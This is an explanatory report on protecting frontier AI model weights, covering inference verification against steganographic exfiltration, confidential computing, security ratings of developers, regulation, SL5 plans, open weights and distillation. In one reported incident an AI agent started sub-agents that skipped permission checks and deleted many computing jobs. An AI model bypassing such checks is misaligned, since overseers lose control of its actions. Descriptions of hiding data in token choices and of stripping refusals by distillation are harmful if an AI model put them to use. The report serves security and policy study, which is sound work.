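A busy service therefore also needs a way to check what its replies contain. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) propose one in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. They assume an intruder fully controls a server and hides the weights in normal-looking text, a technique called steganography. For example, the intruder and an accomplice might agree that "big" stands for 0 and "large" for 1. A filter that looks for strange text would not detect this.

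But the intruder has to change which words the model produces, and the developer can detect this. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the server uses a random number to pick one. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value from which another computer can generate the same sequence. If the developer logs the prompt, the reply and the seed, a separate verification server can repeat the calculation. If it gets "big" where the reply has "large", an intruder may have changed the word.

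Even honest servers sometimes choose different tokens, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order and the tiny rounding differences can tip the choice. In the study's experiments, this left the choice open for only about 2% of tokens. The method estimates how likely each token is to result from honest rounding and flags the unlikely ones. This leaves very little room for an intruder who wants to avoid flags. They can hide data only where more than one token is acceptable, and a position with two acceptable tokens can carry one bit.

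Rinberg and colleagues tested this on four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from a collection of chatbot conversations. For the largest model, they calculate that an intruder could use less than 0.5% of the output's information capacity without being detected, which makes a theft at least 200 times slower. If a service sends out one terabyte a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

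This is an upper bound on what an intruder could send without being flagged, so a real thief would probably send less. But the calculation assumes the weights can't be compressed. A thief who first compressed them tenfold would need about 20 days. An intruder might also find prompts that leave more choices open than ordinary conversations do.

The rate of false alarms is unclear because the paper's abstract puts it below 10⁻² (1%), while its list of contributions gives 10⁻² *per cent* (0.01%). In a million checks where no theft is taking place, the first rate allows up to 10,000 false alarms and the second up to 100. A security team might look into 100 cases by hand, but hardly 10,000. Rinberg and colleagues let each developer decide how to combine the results across users and machines before raising an alert, because the defender can't know how a thief will spread out the data.

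Checking a reply takes less server time than writing it, because the verification server can process the whole text in one pass, while the original server had to produce it token by token. According to the paper, throughput is typically three to ten times higher for the single pass. The developer also needs to check only a random sample. Suppose a service sends 500 million messages a day and 1% of them carry stolen data. A sample of 100,000 messages, or 0.02% of the total, would contain 1,000 of those on average. Rinberg and colleagues describe the overhead as minimal, which seems right for the computing, though a developer would also have to build and guard the verification system.

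Checking replies on a verification server fails if the intruder can corrupt the server, alter the logs or predict which replies the server will check. It also doesn't catch a model that reveals its own weights as part of its normal behaviour, because the server runs the same model and would get the same reply. A limit on outgoing data would still slow such a leak, and it would work just as well on a system whose outputs a second computer couldn't reproduce.

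### Confidential computing

In both of these studies, the intruder can read unencrypted weights on a server. Developers can encrypt weights in storage and in transit, but chips normally need them unencrypted to run the model. Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights while the model runs by keeping them in an enclave, an area that the hardware shields from other software, including the software that manages the machine.

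RAND's experts overwhelmingly regarded confidential computing as the strategic next step for protecting weights. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank possible improvements, and confidential computing came fourth in importance.

An enclave protects the weights only if the developer sets it up properly. RAND specifies that the key to the weights should be generated inside the enclave and never leave it. The enclave should run only code that the developer has approved, and this code should return nothing except the model's answer. Otherwise an attacker could run a program inside the enclave that sends the weights out.

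The protection has to cover more than the chip that does most of the computation. AI models usually run on graphics processing units (GPUs), but a host processor starts the programs and passes the weights to the GPU. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that the enclave covers both, with encryption on the connection between them. A flaw in the host processor's part could therefore expose the weights even if the GPU's part worked perfectly. Large models run on many machines, and one machine without an enclave is enough to break the protection. The largest protected group that Jain and colleagues mention is a single rack of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips, and traffic between racks needs separate encryption.

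Physical attack is the other weakness. In the NVIDIA systems that Jain and colleagues discuss, the GPU's memory holds the weights unencrypted. The enclave controls which programs can read that memory, but it may not stop someone who attaches a probe to the hardware. RAND had already noted in 2024 that GPU enclaves lacked protection against physical attacks. This is a serious gap for developers who rent computers in other companies' data centres, where they can't choose who works near the machines.

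Jain and colleagues think that encrypting the memory as well would cause a prohibitive delay, because a GPU rereads the weights for every step of an answer. They put the delay from existing enclaves at roughly 10–20% and say this is why most inference runs without them. They have an interest in stressing these shortcomings, since they propose a defence to complement enclaves.

### A vault for weights

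RAND's more ambitious proposal is a secure weight module, based on hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that store and use secret keys without revealing them. The module could run the model to answer questions and carry out limited fine-tuning, but its hardware would have no way to output the weights. RAND expects this to be far more robust than its other proposals, because even authorised staff couldn't read the weights and security would depend less on people following the rules.

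A hardware module that protects model weights would be much harder to build than one that protects cryptographic keys. A key is tiny, whereas a frontier model fills many chips that constantly exchange data, so many modules would have to work together efficiently. RAND knew of no such module in 2024. It left open whether modules should be able to copy weights to one another, how to keep them synchronised during training, and how to stop someone from reconstructing the weights from a module's outputs.

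So far the case for weight modules rests mostly on an analogy with keys, plus expert opinion. Gekker and colleagues ranked the modules eighth in importance. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations, but the interests they disclose mainly concern audits, red-teaming (hired attacks that test a system's defences) and oversight of AI agents.

### Scrambling the weights in memory

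Jain and colleagues propose a cheaper defence that runs on existing hardware. The usual software for running models stores the weights in long, unbroken stretches of GPU memory and in a predictable order, so someone who copies the raw memory can work out which parts belong together. Their program, CloakLM, loads the layers in random order, scatters the weights across the memory and moves them from time to time. The legitimate software keeps a map of where everything is, which the thief doesn't have. CloakLM also adds meaningless traffic on the connection between the host and the GPU, which slows down anyone copying data over it.

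The researchers tested CloakLM on models with 8 to 30 billion weights. In about eight hours, an attacker with a copy of the memory could rebuild up to 11 gigabytes of an unprotected model, but not even 64 megabytes of one protected by CloakLM. Each reshuffle took between 1.6 and 3 seconds, and the models otherwise ran at normal speed.

But eight hours is a short test, because a state agency could copy the memory once and spend months working out the right arrangement. The attack also relied on trying different arrangements until one gave the right output, and a thief might find a better method, such as looking for statistical patterns that link neighbouring pieces. To test CloakLM against eavesdropping on the connection between host and GPU, the researchers emulated the attack in software because the real one requires special equipment.

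Jain and colleagues claim only to make theft harder. CloakLM depends on the host computer being secure, because an intruder who controls the host can read the map. It might therefore hinder a data-centre technician with a probe, but not the intruders in the other two studies, who already control the server.

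## How well protected are the leading developers, and could they stop a state?

Outsiders can rarely check which of these defences a company has installed. The most specific public account is a Financial Times story of 4 December 2026, which reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 for protecting their weights. Only SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop states, so if the rating is right, neither company could rely on its defences against a capable intelligence agency.

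### Where does the rating come from?

The newspaper attributed the rating to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not independently verify the account, according to its story as published in Daily Sabah.

Brianna Rosen, who used to work on the National Security Council and has looked into security at both companies, said on the record that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", as Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. A Taiwanese news story, 聯合新聞網's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高*, identifies her as research director of a think tank on AI policy and strategy.

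Neither company claimed a higher level in its reported replies. Newsit reports that OpenAI called the security of its models a core priority and said it has several layers of protection, some of which use AI. Anthropic agreed that it needs to invest more against advanced state threats, and said protecting the strongest models is a matter of national security that needs public and private cooperation.

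Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, adds that Anthropic disputed descriptions of the assessments, saying that RAND made them without access to Anthropic's internal systems. Gupta's account of Anthropic's reply doesn't include this objection. If RAND did lack that access, the assessors could have missed secret defences, but could equally have missed weaknesses.

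SL3 is the lowest level meant to withstand a criminal syndicate, so several news stories were too generous to a company just below it when they explained the rating as good enough to stop cybercriminals. A company that lacks a few SL3 measures may still stop most criminals, but that depends on which measures are missing, and nobody has published that.

Other estimates are similar. Ladish's talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, put most AI companies at SL2 to SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article about models that companies use internally, describes frontier developers' security as broadly equivalent to SL3. The Washington Times (2024) reported in June that Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, had met insiders from several leading developers and found that some companies were very poorly protected against spies.

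These judgements reach similar conclusions, but they may rely on some of the same informants, and none is a published audit. They also give little information about how the companies differ. The Financial Times rating covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, so there is no comparable figure for Google, Meta or xAI (now SpaceXAI).

### What does Anthropic say about its own security?

The main conclusion about Anthropic can be drawn from published documents, without unnamed sources. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the security of its model weights, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog post, summarises the relevant appendix. The company's current protections follow its own ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) standard and are meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. They are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers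 who combine several new zero-days.

Anthropic also states that no frontier developer can currently stop those excluded attackers. This is strong evidence about Anthropic, which has little reason to exaggerate its weakness, but weaker evidence about competitors, whose systems Anthropic presumably cannot inspect.

Despite their similar names, ASL-3 and SL3 are different standards. RAND's SL3 covers attacks by insiders with significant access, while ASL-3 excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats it covers. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined sophisticated insiders as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. Read literally, this definition might include some employees of the cloud companies whose computers Anthropic rents. A developer could therefore meet ASL-3 in full and still fall short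 of SL3, which fits Rosen's description.

The appendix lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people for access to weights, hardware security keys, and a rule that only approved programs may run. Staff with powerful cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. Some of these measures belong to RAND's higher levels, but to reach SL4 a company needs more than a few SL4 measures and must also meet all the requirements of the lower levels. Anthropic redacted its caveats about six of the ten controls and didn't reveal which six, so readers can't tell how well the list describes daily practice.

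Anthropic expects the problem to get harder for three reasons. It keeps adding computers from different providers, some with less mature security than others. It thinks that models' abilities are improving faster than defences. Finally, blocking other ways of getting at a model's abilities, such as false customer accounts and distillation, can increase the demand on the security team, because it makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

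Two incidents in the same report raise doubts about how quickly the company would notice an intruder. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use several models, including Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route stayed open for several weeks and that Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip, then contained the problem within 90 minutes. The contractors did not take any weights or reach customer data.

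In the other incident, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic wasn't logging this employee's AI use. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks.

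Neither incident was an attempt to steal weights, and the systems that hold the weights may have better monitoring. But a thief who copies a file does no visible damage and has no reason to alert anyone.

### What have the developers promised?

Anthropic at least names the attackers it doesn't expect to stop. The other large developers use different measures to describe their aims in their safety frameworks. The table compares ASL-3 with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025), Meta's Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) and xAI's Risk Management Framework (August 2025). Companies revise these documents often, so later versions may differ.

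| Developer | Promise about weights | Attackers it has in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ASL-3 protections | Criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states with new zero-day chains |
| OpenAI | "High" security controls for models with High capability; a stricter standard for Critical ones, which the document leaves open | Not tied to a RAND level |
| Google DeepMind | Recommends roughly SL2 for models that could seriously help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it | Those that the matching RAND level covers |
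| Meta | For high-risk models, access for a core research team only, with protection against hacking and exfiltration | Not specified |
| xAI | Enough security to prevent theft of critical model information | A "motivated non-state actor" |

Google DeepMind is the only one of the five developers to use RAND's levels, which makes its promise the easiest to check in principle. Its framework is also the only one to set a level meant for state attackers, though only SL4, and only for models that could automate AI research. The company presents these levels as recommendations for the whole field, because strict security at one developer achieves less if a rival with a similar model is careless.

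In its framework, Meta promises to protect the most dangerous models only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. Meta could decide that many of the measures in RAND's higher security levels don't meet that condition, because they are expensive and inconvenient.

xAI's promise has the clearest limit. A foreign intelligence agency could steal its best model without xAI having broken its word.

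### What does the law require?

A company can rewrite its own framework, so binding rules offer more assurance. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have passed some. Researchers and standards bodies have written more detailed documents, including a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but companies don't have to follow them.

| Text | What it provides on weights | Does it bind? |
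|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the infrastructure that holds them | Yes |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A security goal that names the attackers a company intends to withstand | Companies choose whether to sign |
| California's SB 53 | A published account of how a large developer secures unreleased weights | Yes, and the developer must follow it |
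| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Yes, from 1 January 2027 |
| NIST SP 800-239 | Names model theft as a major threat to AI data centres | No, and it is a draft |
| RAND's SL3 benchmark | Detailed measures against criminals and insiders | No |
| SL5 standard | Measures against the top operations of the most capable states | No, and it is a draft |

None of the binding laws sets a RAND level or requires a developer to withstand a state. The AI Act's word "adequate" leaves the standard open. The code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025 to help companies comply, partly defines it. Signatories have to plan for insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers they expect. A signatory that expects a state to attempt theft should therefore plan for it, but the company makes the first judgement about which attackers to expect.

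The code exempts a model from these security commitments if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but remains subject to the AI Act.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power. They must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law mainly makes some voluntary promises enforceable. A developer with modest security could comply by describing its practice accurately and sticking to it.

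The rules on reporting a theft differ more than the rules on preventing one. SB 53 counts unauthorised access to a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a quiet theft by a foreign agency might never qualify. Under the European code, signatories should report a serious security breach, including exfiltration of weights, within five days of learning about it. New York gives developers 72 hours to report the incidents its law covers.

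Representative Ro Khanna has also written to five developers asking for information. His request would cover thefts and attempts that caused no injury, but one member of Congress can't compel the companies to answer. Gupta quotes Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, as saying companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

NIST's draft could eventually support such a requirement. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) compares AI data centres with the supercomputers that NIST already has security guidance for. It divides a data centre into zones for computing, storage, outside access and management. AI adds particular risk to the access zone, because that zone accepts requests from customers and may also bring in outside data.

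Their discussion of theft is brief. They call data exfiltration, model theft and data poisoning major threats, and say that operators need to sort data and models by how much protection each requires. They mention that a high-security data centre could limit the rate of traffic in and out. They also say that intruders are hard to detect in a very large data centre, because hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, and the scale and speed of the operation make anomalies hard to spot.

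The draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, the power and cooling systems, suppliers and staff to a separate project. NIST has therefore yet to cover several of the methods that work best for states, such as bribing an employee or tampering with equipment before delivery. The public could comment on the draft until 25 September 2026.

### What would it take to reach SL5?

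The most detailed plan for stopping a state is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The task force that Thiergart co-leads set out this preliminary version in March. It wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to make the switch within six months of deciding to. The draft concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings, chips and a vetted workforce.

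The web edition, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), lists 43 controls in ten families after a June update. They build on a general NIST catalogue of security controls that many high-security organisations already use, so a developer would also need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines.

The draft plan is meant for a developer whose AI systems are close to doing AI research on their own. That developer might earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, which would make it easier to disconnect the model from the internet. The plan's secure network supports development, training and internal use. It has no outside connections, but it may link several sites through encrypted lines.

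Inside this network, smaller "weight enclaves" hold the computers that work directly with the weights. Each enclave sits within one building and runs only tested code with an approved digital signature. A physical limit on outgoing data should prevent theft even if the other measures fail. Somebody would have to carry any larger transfer between enclaves on encrypted storage devices.

The buildings would follow parts of the rules for US intelligence facilities, including shielding to block the signals that electronic equipment gives off. Only people who had passed the top level of a five-level vetting scheme could enter the most sensitive areas unescorted. Vetting at the upper levels includes interviews with the person and their references, and some restrictions continue after the person leaves the company.

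Some of the people who would have to apply the draft helped with it. Its acknowledgements list OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, and Rob Joyce, a former director of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, with a note that being listed doesn't imply endorsement. Their involvement makes it less likely that the plan is unworkable, but it doesn't commit either company to adopting it.

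### What remains unsolved at SL5?

Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's legal powers and information. *Open Questions*, a page from a web copy of the standard, also lists as unresolved whether developers can monitor staff closely enough under the privacy laws of states such as California and Illinois, and how to screen people who aren't US citizens.

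The draft calls for chips that protect a model even if an attacker controls the host computer or physically attacks the hardware. Existing chips with confidential computing don't fully meet either requirement. These features take years to build, so developers need to involve chip makers early. Nobody knows whether suitable chips will be available in time.

The long-distance links between sites might not be secure against a state even with two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link. If they aren't, staff would have to move large amounts of data by hand, which might rule out training one model across several locations.

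The draft also hasn't settled how much data an enclave may send out. This limit matters because it is supposed to work after all other defenses have failed.

Outside data may contain text designed to poison a model, and money alone can't solve this problem. The draft acknowledges that fully dealing with the threat requires research breakthroughs. In the meantime, it proposes isolating incoming data until software and people have checked it. This makes Ladish's claim that security needs no new fundamental science more convincing for theft than for tampering.

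Finally, a company's own security chief or site manager would certify its facilities. Self-certification may be the only practical option without government involvement, but outsiders still couldn't verify the rating.

### Could any company keep its weights from a state?

Researchers disagree about whether any amount of effort would be enough to stop an OC5 attacker. Some of RAND's experts doubt it because such an attacker has vast resources and needs to succeed only once, while the defender has to keep thousands of chips running, buy equipment from many suppliers and trust at least a few people with the file.

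Ladish and the SL5 task force are more hopeful. In his talk, Ladish estimated that SL5 could take five years of research and development, with heavy investment and probably government help. He thought companies lacked the incentive to pay for this work themselves, and that a partnership with the government might be the best approach, though government involvement carries its own risks. Rosen also wants the government to share classified threat assessments and specialist expertise. The experts quoted in 聯合新聞網 blame the present shortfall in security on cost, competition and the government's absence, all of which a government could change.

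The two sides are partly talking about different things. RAND's definition of SL5 requires only a plausible claim of protection, and the SL5 draft applies to a model that stays on an isolated network. Neither implies that a model serving millions of customers over the internet will stay secret for years, and the sceptics are probably right about such a model. A developer that wants SL5 for a model would have to keep it for internal use, or accept weaker protection once it goes on sale.

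Even intelligence agencies have had trouble keeping secrets. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, took many of its classified documents. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the same agency's hacking tools, one of which helped spread the WannaCry attack of 2017.

The closest parallel to stolen weights is the CIA's loss of material about its hacking tools. WikiLeaks began publishing the material in 2017, and a court later convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA software engineer, of leaking it. A CIA task force estimated that the employee responsible had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The upper figure is several times the size of a frontier model, so file size is little protection against an insider who can connect a storage device. The task force also concluded that the agency might still have been unaware of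 the loss if the thief had given the data to a foreign state instead of publishing it.

These cases suggest that government-style vetting and isolated networks are not enough. The organisations involved lost some of their most valuable secrets even though they have more experience and stronger legal powers than an AI company, and their staff expect to be watched.

But the CIA lacked many of these defences, so its case does not show that the full set fails. The task force found that staff shared administrator passwords and could reach old data indefinitely, and that there were no effective controls on removable storage. RAND's middle levels would already forbid much of this. Almost nobody has to read the weights to do their job, so in this respect they are also easier to protect than documents and hacking tools, which many people do have to read.

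The public record is a poor guide to how often agencies keep their secrets. Agencies don't announce their successes, and they can't announce thefts they haven't noticed. Both omissions may be large, and they bias the record in opposite directions.

A defence that is good enough for one year may also not be good enough for five, because the risk of theft accumulates over the years as it does over repeated attempts. With an independent 20% chance of theft each year, the risk over five years is about 67%. To keep the five-year risk below 10%, a developer would have to hold the yearly risk to about 2%. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody can measure the probabilities for a real company.

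But a developer doesn't always need five years. If it mainly wants to stay ahead of a rival state, it may have to protect each model only until the next generation makes it less valuable. The task force's timetable is tight even for this purpose. Its draft cites OpenAI's expectation of automated AI researchers by 2028, when the draft's own target period for SL5 begins. If a company waits until it has such a system before deciding to switch, the model would have weaker protection during the six months of preparation.

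SL4 would be worth having even if the sceptics are right about SL5. RAND estimates that even the top cyber powers can each carry out only a few OC5 operations a year. To breach a developer at SL4, a state would have to use one of those operations, which it might prefer to use elsewhere.

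## Does theft matter if the same abilities spread by other routes?

Even if a developer kept its weights safe from every intelligence agency, the same abilities could spread by other routes. Other companies publish models that anyone can download, and the best of these are not far behind the leading closed models. Competitors can train their own models on a closed model's answers, and researchers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. A sceptic can therefore argue that strong security isn't worth the money or the slower research, because anyone, including a terrorist group, will be able to download a model with the same abilities within months instead of stealing one.

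### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI estimates that the first open-weight model to match a closed model's score is released about four months after the closed model. The scores come from Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The UK AI Security Institute estimates a lag of four to seven months, but its estimate covers only cyber tasks.

The average lag of open-weight models behind closed ones across many tests may not hold for the abilities that matter most, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers can also train a model with popular benchmarks in mind, so an open-weight model may match a closed one on the tests but do worse on unfamiliar work. The real lag would then be longer than estimated.

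Counting from a model's public release can also understate a thief's lead. A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and a thief could take it during that time. If a model spends three months in internal use and an open-weight model matches it four months after release, someone who steals it at the start could be seven months ahead of those who wait for the open-weight model.

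How much a delay of about four months matters depends on the danger. If the danger is the first model that can help an amateur build a weapon, secrecy postpones it once. In a competition between states, the delay recurs with each generation of models. As long as the lag lasts, a state that waits for open-weight models stays that far behind, while one that steals each new model keeps up.

### Should developers publish weights at all?

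Many technology companies think the spread of these abilities is mostly good, and they argue for it in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August and read the letter as an attempt to prevent US government limits on open models. Google and OpenAI signed after the launch although they sell mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), but Anthropic did not sign.

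The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without training a model themselves or paying frontier prices for every task. They expect more competition among model developers, chip sellers and cloud providers. Customers can also keep control of their data and avoid depending on a single supplier.

On safety, the signatories point out that closed models can be breached too, and may fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. They also argue that if a few companies hold all the most advanced models, each becomes a single point of failure, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Hugging Face, one of the signatories, had learned this that same month, when it needed an open-weight model to investigate a break-in to its own systems.

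The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer can't control a published model and modified versions are hard to trace. They want protections tied to demonstrated harms rather than a ban.

Opponents of publication can accept most of this and still object to publishing the most dangerous models. The letter's comparison of open weights with open-source software is weak on this point. When programmers publish a fix for a flaw in open-source software, users have good reason to install it. A developer can publish a safer version of a model too, but someone who wants the dangerous version will keep it and can cheaply remove its refusals. Equal access also helps defenders more in some fields than in others. A company can use a model to find and fix flaws in its own software within days, but nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine that fast. If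 a model that could help design a pathogen is restricted only after demonstrated harm, that harm might be an epidemic.

Both camps have money at stake. Many signatories sell chips, cloud computing or software and benefit when models are cheap, while Anthropic sells access to closed models. A middle course is to test a maliciously trained version of a model before publishing the weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, though this works only if the tests are good.

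### How does distillation work?

A company that can't download a closed model, or steal it, can still learn from its answers. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. To distil someone else's model, a company could proceed as follows:

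1. It chooses the abilities it wants, such as fixing software, and writes or generates many prompts that call for them.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher through ordinary accounts and saves the answers.
3. It discards bad answers, for example code that fails its tests.
4. It trains the student to produce the answers that are left.
5. It tests the student, finds its weak points and goes back to the teacher with new prompts.

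In the fourth step, the student sees a prompt *x* and the teacher's answer, a series of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = −Σ log *q*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁),

where *q* is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token. With natural logarithms, a token to which the student gives a 10% chance adds 2.3 to the loss, and one to which it gives 90% adds only 0.1. The student therefore learns to write what the teacher would have written. Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are especially useful because the student can learn a method from them as well as a result.

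None of this requires a break-in. The developer sells answers to anyone with an account, and the copier breaks the terms of service, perhaps under a false name. Isolated networks and two-person approval don't help, since the developer means to send these answers to customers.

### Who has distilled whose models?

In a letter reported by Reuters, Anthropic accused the Chinese technology company Alibaba of the largest known campaign to illicitly extract capabilities from its models (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026. In February it had accused three other Chinese companies of a combined 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts.

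If spread evenly, the later campaign's exchanges come to about 26 per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily match. The volume of data isn't suspicious either. If the average answer had 1,000 tokens, the answers would total roughly 115 gigabytes, far less than a frontier model's weights. Each answer is also useful on its own, unlike a small fragment of stolen weights.

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's attribution, because only Anthropic can see the accounts. The company also wanted the letter's recipients, two US senators, to help it get new legislation. It asked Congress to penalise Chinese laboratories that distil US models and to close loopholes that give them access to advanced chips, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Music publishers are suing Anthropic itself, saying it trained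 Claude on song lyrics without a licence. Anthropic says this training was fair use.

Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese newspaper. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) instead quoted Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He called distillation a widely used technique and said the accusation was an attempt to hold back Chinese technology.

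The NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made broader accusations in an advisory of 8 September 2026. They claim that six Chinese companies have extracted billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024, and that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy. The table combines details from SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

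| Company | Models it allegedly distilled | What it allegedly wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models, from late 2024 | Training data for R1 and V3, including legal work, agent tasks and written reasoning |
| Moonshot AI | 18 US models, from mid-2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5 | Coding, mathematics and agent tasks for Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5, in late 2025 | Customer service and agent tasks for Qwen |
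| MiniMax | Claude and Gemini models | Reasoning and reinforcement learning data for M2 |
| StepFun | Claude and GPT-5 models, in late 2025 and early 2026 | Coding and agent tasks for Step 4 |
| Z.AI | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, by mid-2026 | Written reasoning |

The agencies describe a grey market of "transfer stations", which resell access to US models cheaply and hide who is using them. When a developer blocked one route, the operators' software switched to another. MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Some developers hide their models' reasoning, so DeepSeek allegedly asked models to imagine and describe the reasoning behind answers they had already given.

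The advisory is much more specific than a general complaint about copying, but some of its claims need care. It dates Alibaba's alleged activity to late 2025, so it doesn't confirm the campaign that Anthropic dates to spring 2026. DeepSeek allegedly used GPT-5, among other models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after DeepSeek published V3 and R1. Answers from GPT-5 could therefore have improved only later versions of DeepSeek's models. The agencies say the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld points out that they present no direct evidence of state direction.

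The Next Web reported that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. China's Ministry of Commerce had already answered the accusation against Moonshot, in a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*. The ministry said that the US claims lacked any evidence and that many US companies had distilled Chinese models for their own research.

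The ministry also pointed to the very short interval between the release of US and Chinese models, presumably because it leaves little time for copying. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 dates from 9 June 2026, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Five weeks is too short to train a frontier model from scratch on another model's answers. But a company could add such answers to a nearly finished model in post-training, so the timing doesn't rule out copying.

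### What does distillation leave behind?

Distillation reliably copies only the behaviour that the distiller's prompts bring out. The student model can learn to fix software as the teacher does and still be poor at tasks that the teacher was never asked to do. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, said that distillation lets foreign companies release models that "appear" to match US ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). If the match is partly superficial, benchmark scores will make the foreign models' lag look shorter than it is.

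The copier also needs a good base model, chips and engineers, so distillation is mostly limited to companies that already build large models. It saves them part of the cost of research and post-training, but doesn't give them the teacher's weights or architecture. A small criminal group would get more from downloading the finished student model, if its developer publishes the weights.

Safeguards don't reliably carry over when a model is distilled. The student model learns to refuse dangerous requests only from its training data, and whoever distills it can leave the refusals out. Anthropic warned the senators that developers often release distilled models with weak safeguards.

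A model's safeguards limit what others can copy through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. If the model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, a distiller who asks gets only a refusal, whereas someone who stole the weights could remove the refusals and get whatever the model knows about the subject. Distillation is therefore a poorer substitute for theft where the danger is greatest. However, some prompts will get past the safeguards, and general reasoning skill may be dangerous when combined with other information.

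In 2024, RAND's experts rated the feasibility of distillation at 2 out of 5 for criminal syndicates and 3 for the top state operations. If six companies have done it for nearly two years, those scores look too low, at least for copying particular abilities. Nobody has shown that distillation can reproduce an entire frontier model.

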